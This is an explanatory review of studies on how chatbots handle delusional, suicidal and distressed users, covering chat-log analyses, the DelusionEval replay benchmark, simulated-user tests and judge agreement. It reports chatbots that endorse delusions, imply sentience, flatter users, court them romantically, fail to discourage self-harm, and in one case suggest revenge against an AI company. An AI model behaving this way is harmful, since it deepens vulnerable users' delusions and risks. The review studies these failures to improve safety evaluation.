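The paper gives inconsistent values for the last of these figures. In its introduction and a chart, chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in a passage in the results the share is 17%. That is also the rounded share of cases in which they discouraged violence, so the passage may contain an error. Even at 17%, the chatbots encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it. In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and taking revenge afterwards.

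### What the logs can establish

Moore and colleagues relied on people who came forward and left out logs without signs of delusion, so every log they studied contains delusions. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots summarise and praise just as often in long, harmless conversations about a novel or a business plan, then the 80% figure reflects how chatbots behave in long conversations generally, more than anything specific to delusional spirals. Logs from heavy users who came to no harm would help show whether this is the case.

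Unlike a simulation, the logs show that these failures happened in products people were using. Where the researchers could identify the model, about 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats, but had too little data to compare the two models.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. After either of them expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This could be because romantic replies keep people talking, or because people who are already attached to a chatbot both write more and flirt more.

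The median conversation was only 14 messages long, although the longest had 5,067. Many spirals continued across dozens or hundreds of separate chats. One user had the chatbot write a description of its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring the same character back. A safeguard that only counts messages within one chat would start from zero in each new chat. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to address this gap, at least for suicide and violence.

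### How DelusionEval replays a conversation

Logs can't show how a newer model would have behaved. For this, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned the same collection into a replay evaluation, which they published in August 2026. It works like this:

1. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping passages of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they looked for passages in which the behaviour was frequent, and checked the candidates by hand. They kept 589 different histories from 18 users.
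2. The model under test receives one of these histories up to a message from the user. The old chatbot's replies are still in it. The model writes the next reply.
3. GPT-5.1, acting as the automated judge, scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. A score at or above a set cutoff counts as a yes.
4. The software sets the new reply aside, goes back to the original conversation and moves on to the user's next message. A full passage gives about ten replies to score.
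5. The result for each behaviour is the percentage of replies that count as a yes.

A low percentage is good for most of the behaviours, but a high one is good for the two protective behaviours, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence.

| Behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
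| Claims grand significance | 81.8% | 45.1% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| Implies it is sentient | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Discourages violence | 19.1% | 7.2% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of the relevant replies. It never facilitated self-harm, but it failed to discourage it in 30% of replies. That figure is not the share of suicidal users it abandoned, because each passage gives several replies, and a reply that simply continues the discussion after an earlier warning can count as a failure.

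Larger models weren't reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% on the relationship behaviours, which include romantic interest, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.6%. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies, fewer than Opus 4.7, but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%. As in DistressBench, a model that was good at avoiding harm could still be bad at giving help.

Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. The researchers could read the reasoning of a larger Qwen model, and it often justified going along with the user by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then replied as a loving being born for a mission, continuing the character set up in the conversation history.

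### Why GPT-4o does better in the replay than in the logs

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original chatbot messages in these passages. When the researchers ran it again on the same histories, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of replies, compared with 85.4% in the logs. The rate was lower mainly because the researchers had deliberately picked passages in which the behaviour was frequent, not because OpenAI had fixed the model in between.

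Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's delusion in half of its replies, with some variation by chance. If researchers keep only the passages in which it did so at least eight times out of ten, it will probably endorse the delusion well below 80% of the time when it writes those replies again. Comparing a new model's results with the original ones would therefore favor the new model, even if it were no safer.

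Moore and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The app may have given GPT-4o extra instructions or memories of earlier chats, or used a slightly different version of the model, and the replay includes none of these. In that case the replay would underestimate how badly some models behave in real use. Both explanations can be true, and the study can't separate them.

The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline than the logs. GPT-5.4 still endorsed delusions far less often than the rerun did, at 1.2% against 36.7%. But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.8%) both endorsed them much more often than the rerun, although Grok looks like an improvement when compared with the logs.

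Selection has the reverse effect on the protective behaviours. The researchers chose passages for these in which the old chatbot had discouraged harm at least once, so the logs make it look more protective than it usually was. Opus 4.7 discouraged violence less often than the old chatbots in the logs but about twice as often as the rerun GPT-4o. The figures for violence come from only 20 passages and four users, so small differences between models mean little. The main comparisons between GPT models are more reliable, and their direction stayed the same when the researchers left out any one participant.

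### The user never answers the new reply

A user might write that her radio is sending her messages. In the original conversation, the old chatbot tells her she has a rare gift, and she excitedly asks what the messages mean. In the replay, the new model tells her that the radio isn't speaking to her and asks when she last slept. The software scores this reply but leaves it out of the conversation. At the next step, the model receives the old chatbot's praise and her excited question instead.

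A replay therefore can't show whether a better reply would have helped. The woman might have gone to bed or called her sister, or she might have become angry and moved to a chatbot that agreed with her. In this kind of test, the effects of good or bad replies can't build up over the conversation. For example, a model tested at the three-hundredth message gets no credit if it would have prevented the spiral at the third.

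The replay may also put models in situations they would rarely reach on their own. Anthropic makes this point about its own version, which measures whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes rather than how it would handle the conversation from the start. Users do encounter this situation, though, when a company replaces the model behind its app or moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model partway through, and the new model has to continue from what the old one wrote.

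A replay has the advantage of using a real person's words. The histories in DelusionEval contain private jokes, invented names and theories that took weeks to develop, and a simulated user might struggle to produce anything like them. Every model also receives the same messages, so a difference between two models can't come from one of them having an easier user.

### Length or accumulated content

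The main test uses short passages from long conversations. To study the effect of length, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no added messages and 41.1% of the time with 350. Its delusional behaviour also increased, and it discouraged violence less often.

Some of that rise may come from differences in the passages being compared. The 41.1% covers only passages with at least 350 messages before them, while the 30.0% covers all passages. People may be in a worse state by that point in a conversation, and their messages may be harder to answer well. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the researchers couldn't reliably remove identifying details from the longer histories and so can't release them.

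There is a further question about what the added messages do. A model might lose track of its safety training simply because there is so much text. Or it might be copying what the text contains, such as 100 earlier replies in which a chatbot called the user a prophet. The researchers tried to separate these with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

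y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1)

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that show the same behaviour. β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same, and β₂ is the effect of a 10-point increase in p when N stays the same.

With the share held constant, 100 more messages raised the relationship behaviours by about 6 percentage points and the delusional ones by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. At that rate, discouraging harm would fall by about 14 points over 350 messages, roughly in line with the 11-point change for self-harm. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm.

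Moore and colleagues conclude that length has an effect beyond that of what the chatbot had accumulated. This holds for earlier instances of the same behaviour, the one thing they controlled for, but a long history also contains everything the user wrote, including the growing detail of the delusion and the user's growing attachment. A chatbot that has accepted a romantic role for 300 messages may be less likely to discourage self-harm firmly, and the regression would attribute that to length.

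The result therefore rules out the simplest form of copying, but it doesn't show that length alone makes the model do worse. Simhi and colleagues found weaker carryover between unrelated questions, which suggests that content matters a good deal. A better test would compare histories of the same length, such as 350 messages of the real spiral and 350 messages in which the same person talks about cooking and work. If the model did equally badly after both, length would be the more likely cause.

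If the length of the conversation causes the problem, starting a new chat or shortening the history might be enough to fix it. But if the cause is the content, a summary that repeats the delusion could bring the problem into the next chat, unless it also marks the belief as a warning sign. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gives some support for adding such a warning. In that study, delusion-related language increased over extended conversations with AI, but giving the model a running score of that language reduced or reversed the increase.

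## Simulated users and real people

Unlike the user in a replayed conversation, a simulated user can respond to whatever the model being tested writes. Simulation also avoids exposing people in crisis to a chatbot that may harm them, and it gives every model the same simulated person to talk to. But the scores apply to real people only to the extent that simulated users behave like them.

### One simulated conversation

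Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. They work mostly at Spring Health, a mental-health care company. They decided against fixed scripts, which can't react to what the chatbot writes. They also decided against paying people to act out crises, which is expensive, too slow for testing every new model and ethically questionable. In VERA-MH, one language model plays the user and another judges the transcript. With an invented persona, it works like this:

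1. The evaluator takes one of 100 personas. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. Belli and colleagues assigned the other characteristics at random, including isolation, access to care and willingness to disclose. This persona is a 34-year-old woman at high risk who has just lost her job, lives alone and rarely talks about her feelings.
2. A language model receives the persona and writes her first message, which asks for tips on sleeping better. The chatbot suggests a regular bedtime. She replies that it hardly matters any more. The conversation can last up to 30 turns, but the simulated user may leave earlier if it expects nothing more of use.
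3. The judge answers up to 35 questions about the transcript, mostly yes/no and one at a time. They cover detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive and respecting the limits of an AI. The most serious failures come first. If the chatbot never asked what she meant by "hardly matters", the judge rates its confirmation of risk as having high potential for harm and moves on to the next dimension. It gives the top rating, best practice, only if it finds no failure in that dimension.
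4. After two conversations with every persona, the software calculates how often the chatbot received each rating, leaving out conversations where the dimension wasn't relevant. If 20 of 200 conversations contain no risk and the chatbot gets the worst rating for confirming risk in 45 of the rest, the result is 45 out of 180, or 25%.

Belli and colleagues estimate that this costs about $220 per provider, so a developer can afford to repeat it for each new model. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 this way. Each model gets 20 percentages instead of one score. These show where the model fails but, as Belli and colleagues acknowledge, make models harder to compare.

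Every chatbot talks to the same personas but receives different messages. If one chatbot asks a simulated user what she meant and another doesn't, their conversations diverge. This is the advantage of simulated users over a script, but it also means one chatbot may get an easier conversation by chance.

The most detailed results come from an earlier version with ten personas. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across the five dimensions, 30.7% of the clinicians' ratings were best practice, 33.6% were suboptimal with low potential for harm, 23.9% were high potential for harm, and the rest were "not relevant". The chatbots were particularly weak at confirming risk. The automated judge gave the worst rating in half of the conversations because the chatbot hadn't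 established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Chatbots were also weak at exploring risk in K-Bench, which used different simulated users and a different rubric.

### What "realistic" means

Researchers use the word "realistic" for several different properties:

- Realistic wording means that the simulated user's messages look like those people write in the same situation, with similar length, tone and spelling.
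- Realistic behaviour means that, given the same replies, the simulated user discloses, resists, misunderstands and leaves about as often as people do, and at similar points. A group of simulated users should also differ from one another as much as people do.
- Correct ranking means that if one chatbot does better than another with simulated users, it also serves people better.

A simulated user could write realistically, in lower case with misspelled words, but still describe its suicidal thoughts fully in the first message, which is probably unrealistic behaviour. Someone choosing between two chatbots mainly needs a correct ranking, but a developer who wants to know how often its chatbot will fail also needs simulated users to behave realistically.

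Most checks, including K-Bench's, have concentrated on wording or on a general impression.

### Clinicians' ratings of VERA-MH's users

The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports a small first check in which clinicians generally found the simulated users highly realistic. The larger study by Bentley and colleagues was less favourable. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians rated the users' presentation of mental-health problems 3.43 on average and their way of communicating 2.89. Some said that the users repeated themselves.

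The results for disclosure are more worrying. The researchers had instructed each simulated user to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot, but clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings. Guessing among three levels would be right about a third of the time, so the instruction seems to have had little visible effect. Most wrong ratings were off by only one level, as most wrong guesses would be. Clinicians identified the users' intended level of suicide risk much more often, in 71.6% of ratings, but when they didn't, they nearly always saw less risk than the researchers had intended.

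Clinicians rated disclosure as low in 27.4% of conversations, so the test did include some guarded users. But a developer can't rely on the persona's label to find those conversations and see how its chatbot handles guarded people.

Belli and colleagues doubt that clinicians' impressions are the right standard. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots, so a simulated user that seems too blunt to a therapist may be typical of chatbot users. Real chat logs would be a better comparison.

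Belli and colleagues fixed some obvious faults in their simulated users. Early versions wrote several polished paragraphs, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Later ones write shorter messages, and many leave in apparent frustration. But they leave because their instructions allow it, and the team doesn't compare when simulated users leave with when real people do.

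### MindEval's patients are too easy

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models conduct a therapy-like conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays 50 simulated patients, each with a detailed life story, in conversations of 20 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scores each conversation as a whole from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

All 12 models averaged below 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 3.83, followed by GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). The small Qwen3-4B came last with 2.16. Models scored highest for ethical and professional conduct and lowest for avoiding problems typical of AI, such as long-winded or unnatural replies. They did up to 5% worse with patients who had severe symptoms, and considerably worse when conversations ran to 40 messages. All of these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models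 would do.

For the realism check, ten psychologists played patients based on the same kind of profile while talking to a chatbot. As in K-Bench's check, the researchers compared messages by meaning. They plotted 432 of the psychologists' messages on a two-dimensional map, alongside simulated messages for the same patients. The average distance between human and simulated messages was 40.5 with MindEval's full instructions and 63.6 with a one-sentence instruction. The full instructions clearly helped, but the distance has no natural unit, and this kind of map doesn't reliably preserve long distances. Pombal and colleagues also don't give the average distance between messages from different psychologists, which would show how close 40.5 is to the best possible result. Because the psychologists were only acting as patients, the check doesn't directly show how closely the simulated messages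 resemble those of real patients.

The map was more informative about behaviour. One cluster contained short messages in which patients accepted or turned down a suggestion, and the messages in which a patient didn't immediately agree came mostly from the psychologists. Their written comments fit this pattern. One psychologist called the simulated patient "too easy to work with" because it shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once.

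Correcting this is difficult. When the model followed a profile closely, it tended to produce a caricature, such as a lawyer with a traumatic old case who always sounded ominous. When the researchers restricted its style too much, all the patients began to behave alike, for example by never sharing anything.

MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and other emergencies. Pombal and colleagues originally included a criterion for crisis management, but models either responded safely every time or refused to take part, so the scores barely varied.

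### SIM-VAIL's users look for failures

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) studies replies that seem kind but keep a person's problem going. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether their hands are clean enough. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a few minutes, and then they ask again. A single-message test could score that reassurance as supportive, even though repeated reassurance strengthens the compulsion.

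The SIM-VAIL test combines five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten exchanges, and an automated judge scored every reply.

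Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it generally increased as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for it and Grok 4 highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. The user's aim also affected the replies. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received few concerning replies, but received more when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or approval for something risky.

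These users differ from MindEval's because Weilnhammer and colleagues told them to look for failures. One persona, for example, is a depressed person who invites the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve, with the stated goal of testing whether it reinforces such beliefs. A real depressed person might accept some comfort, change the subject or end the conversation. A simulated user with a goal keeps pushing, and this persistence may cause part of the rise in concerning behaviour. The results show that these failures can happen within ten exchanges, but not how often they happen to real people.

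Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the judge, but not whether the simulated users were realistic. The ranking may also be biased, because the chatbot rated safest was the same model that played the users, and it may find messages in its own style easier to handle. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores to the first, but that doesn't rule out this bias.

| | VERA-MH, early version | MindEval | SIM-VAIL |
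|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | Suicide risk | Therapy-like, no emergencies | Five psychological vulnerabilities |
| Simulated users | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Models tested | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Conversations | 90 | 600 | 810 |
| Model playing the user | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Comparison used to check realism | Clinicians' impressions | Psychologists acting as patients | None described |

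### Simulated patients resemble one another

Real questionnaire answers allow a stricter check of whether simulated patients vary as people do. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with tens of thousands of real respondents. On the main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

The researchers compared people and models with the same total score, so that differences in severity couldn't explain the result. A total of 18 can arise in many ways. One person might score 3 on the first six symptoms and 0 on the last three, while another scores 0 on the first three and 3 on the rest. A third might score 2 on everything. The researchers measured variation by adding up the differences between two people's answers:

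D = average of Σ|xₖ − yₖ|

Here xₖ and yₖ are two respondents' answers about symptom k. The first two people in the example differ by 18 points. Two people who both score 2 on every symptom differ by 0.

Simulated patients mostly resembled a person who scores 2 on every item. Among responses with high PHQ-9 totals, pairs from real respondents differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as pairs from the same model. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of these responses, whereas roughly half of real people with the same totals answered "not at all" for at least one symptom. The models also exaggerated severity. When told they were mildly depressed, they gave a median total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

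Acting alone doesn't explain this. In a separate study of post-traumatic symptoms, researchers asked uninjured students to fake an injury for a tuition discount. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. The human groups were small, but this suggests that people pretending to be ill may be better stand-ins for patients than language models.

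This uniformity limits what a test can measure. The researchers built an interviewer that asked simulated patients about their symptoms. When they gave the patients only a severity level, the patients had almost every symptom, so an interviewer that paid attention to the answers would have scored no better than one that marked every symptom as present. The same could happen in a crisis test if every simulated user who seems low is also hopeless, sleepless and alone, because a chatbot would lose no points by assuming all three.

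This evidence comes from questionnaires and scripted interviews, not from people asking a chatbot for help. Even with more detailed personas from two published simulators, simulated users' answers remained 1.6 to 4.8 times less varied than those of real respondents.

Other comparisons are closer to conversation but don't study people seeking help. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, had novice counsellors talk to fellow trainees acting as clients and to clients played by Mixtral 8x7B, an old model. They found both similarities and differences between the two kinds of conversation. *PSI-Bench* (2026) introduces a way to score simulated depression patients by how closely their conversations match human reference conversations.

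In *PatientAct* (2026), an automated judge ranked client simulators differently from human raters, and it ranked an older simulator with a fixed profile first for how it paced disclosure. No published study appears to have had both real and simulated people in crisis talk to the same chatbot.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

The most direct comparisons come from customer service, where nobody is at risk. They use τ-bench, in which a customer, normally a simulated user, asks an AI agent to change an order or a flight, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in a database.

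In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model playing the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A reader could mistake that 9-point difference for progress between two versions of an agent, although the agent was the same in both cases.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With the US participants it was 45.2%, a small difference because larger ones partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the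 time with people. Some of the second difference is probably chance, since an agent can fail a task five times out of five and still be able to do it.

The simulated users also matched some groups less closely than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

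Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each group. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer relying on the simulation would work on the agent's mistakes and might never improve how it handles confused customers. Simulated patients also did better than people in the Oxford medical trial.

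Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested 31 simulators against 451 people on 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. These models gave more information at once than people did, stayed polite and rarely blamed the agent. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's.

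Models also rated the same conversations more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did and reported more willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

In both studies, the human customers were acting too. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 conversations that people had started for their own reasons, half about coding and half about writing. They gave 24 simulators the same goals, had a language model describe each user's behaviour, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Comparing the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster reveals two kinds of error. A simulator can miss a common behaviour, for example if 30% of real users are curt but only 3% of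 simulated ones are, or overproduce a rare one, for example if 5% of real users thank the chatbot at length but 40% of simulated ones do.

The researchers combined both errors in a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster, M is the average of the two, and KL measures how far one set of shares is from another. The result is 0 when the shares are identical. On coding, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gaps were larger for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some behaviours well, such as rejecting a proposed solution, but it did not reproduce terse, commanding users, and it added greetings and thanks.

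### From customer service to distress

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, and their percentages certainly shouldn't be applied there. Returning a pair of shoes has a correct outcome that a program can check, and a customer has little reason to hide what they want. The direction of the error is more likely to be the same, because psychologists noticed the same openness and compliance in MindEval's simulated patients, and early simulated users in VERA-MH were excessively grateful.

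The consequences could be worse when the user is in distress. A customer who leaves out an order number will usually give it when the agent asks. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may deny them when first asked, test the chatbot with a smaller problem or close the app after one clumsy reply. A simulated user that explains everything and stays for 20 messages gives a chatbot several chances to recover that a real person might not.

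Simulated users aren't always easier than real people, though. SIM-VAIL's users push harder than many people would, so a chatbot could look more dangerous with them than it is in ordinary use. Subtracting a few points therefore can't correct a simulation score, because the right correction would depend on the model playing the user, its instructions and the people it is meant to represent.

Better instructions have mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Supplying information about a real person works better. In *The Average Patient*, giving the model a real person's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews. Mixing simulators that behave differently can also help. Mehri and colleagues alternated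 at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226, still far above 0.028.

### Can an unrealistic simulation rank models correctly?

A defender of simulation could accept these criticisms and still argue that evaluators mostly want to know which chatbot is better. If simulated users inflate every chatbot's score by the same amount, the ranking is still correct.

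This works only if the missing behaviour affects all chatbots about equally. Suppose Model A gives excellent support when a person states the danger but rarely asks about it, while Model B asks routinely and gives slightly weaker support. The invented figures below show how often each model responds well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who state the danger at once | 95% | 90% |
| Users who reveal it only when asked | 30% | 80% |
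| Simulation in which everyone states it at once | 95% | 90% |
| Real use in which half of users do | 62.5% | 85% |

The simulation ranks Model A first, but Model B serves people much better. The ranking is wrong because the models differ in the skill that the simulated users never require. Real models also differ in this skill, as K-Bench's risk exploration scores showed.

Some evidence supports the use of simulated users. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5 as the simulated patient in MindEval, 57 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models (86%) kept their order and nine reversed. Broad differences between models also recur across methods. Grok 4 had the worst scores in SIM-VAIL, and the later Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than the GPT, Claude and Gemini flagships in DelusionEval, which uses messages from real people.

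Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because simulators share many habits. Mehri and colleagues found a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between simulators, while no simulator came nearly that close to real users. If Claude and GPT-5 both play patients who open up right away, they can agree on a ranking that would be different with guarded patients.

The customer-service studies don't settle the question. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, so they had no ranking to check, and Zhou and colleagues based their main comparison on a single agent. The Oxford trial included only three chatbots, too few to test a ranking. So the defence is plausible for large differences between models and largely untested for small ones, such as the 0.23 points between first and fourth place in MindEval.

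Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many systems with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the systems rank in the same order. Researchers can't do that with people in acute danger. They could do it with people who have milder problems, including some who are slow to open up, while a clinician watches, as in the Boston trial of AMIE. If the ranking changed, it would be hard to trust the simulated ranking for a crisis. If it held, the simulated ranking would be more credible for a crisis, but still unproven for the people who hide the most.

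## Who decides whether a reply was good

Even a conversation with a real person has no score until someone rates the chatbot's replies, and judges can rate the same reply very differently. Suppose a woman writes that she is exhausted and feels like a burden to her family. The chatbot replies warmly, tells her she sounds clinically depressed and suggests a quiet weekend. She feels understood, and a stranger who reads the exchange finds the reply kind. A clinician objects that the chatbot diagnosed her and never asked about suicide. An automated judge's score depends on whether its rubric mentions diagnosing users or asking about suicide.

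| Judge | Well placed to notice | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Signs of danger and departures from accepted practice | Who the person is and what they did next |
| Outside reader | Tone and clarity | Clinical errors, and anything the text leaves out |
| Automated judge | Whether thousands of replies contain the items in a rubric | Implied meaning and some kinds of harm |
| Person in the conversation | Whether the reply fits their situation and how it affected them | Errors and dangers they can't recognise |

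Large benchmarks mostly rely on automated judges, and their makers usually defend this by showing that the judges agree with clinicians. But a simple percentage of agreement can be very misleading.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on 90% of replies and still disagree about nearly all the dangerous ones. In this invented example, two clinicians each label the same 100 replies as safe or dangerous:

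| | B says safe | B says dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 89 | 5 |
| A says dangerous | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 replies. But each of them called 94 replies safe, so they would have agreed most of the time even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Both would say "safe" by chance for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of replies and "dangerous" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, so pₑ is about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If half the replies had been dangerous and the clinicians had still agreed on 90, with the disagreements evenly split, kappa would have been 0.80.

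The low figure reflects a real problem, since the clinicians flagged 11 replies as dangerous between them and agreed on only one. An automated judge that labeled every reply safe would match Clinician A's ratings 94% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and it would miss all six replies she considered dangerous.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common failures are. The same two raters would get a higher kappa on a set with more dangerous replies. For safety, it helps to also report sensitivity, the share of dangerous replies that a judge flags.

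### The VERA-MH validation study

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement in VERA-MH with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but works with more than two raters. After training, three clinicians rated each of the 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions. Their alpha was 0.77, above the researchers' minimum of 0.70 for reliable ratings. The alpha between the automated judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and for three other models it ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. Belli and colleagues conclude from the study that the judge's output can generally be trusted in this setting.

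The 0.81 measures the judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus, the rating that at least two of the three had chosen. Using the consensus removes much of the clinicians' individual inconsistency, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the judge was more reliable than they were. When the researchers treated the judge as one more individual rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. That is a good result, roughly what another trained clinician would have achieved.

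The judges were less reliable at catching the worst replies. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 of 450 ratings. The four judges gave the same rating in 77% to 85% of those cases, so each missed between 16 and 24. GPT-4o also rarely gave a reply the worst rating for diagnosing the user. It did this in 1 of 90 ratings, compared with 27 of 270 for the clinicians.

Agreement also varied with the chatbot under test. The GPT-4o judge had an alpha of 0.92 with the clinicians' consensus on conversations with GPT-4o, but 0.71 on those with the newer Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so the GPT-4o judge's favouritism towards its own replies probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In practice sessions, the clinicians were also less consistent when a chatbot wrote longer, more complex replies. The difference is uncertain because there were only 30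 conversations per chatbot, but developers should be wary of assuming that a judge validated on one chatbot works equally well on its successors.

The clinicians all agreed in about three quarters of cases. When two disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

### Why clinicians disagree

In a second study, psychiatrists agreed much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

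The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), used here to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters and random error. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for even fair agreement. The psychiatrists differed most on replies about psychosis and suicide, and least on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

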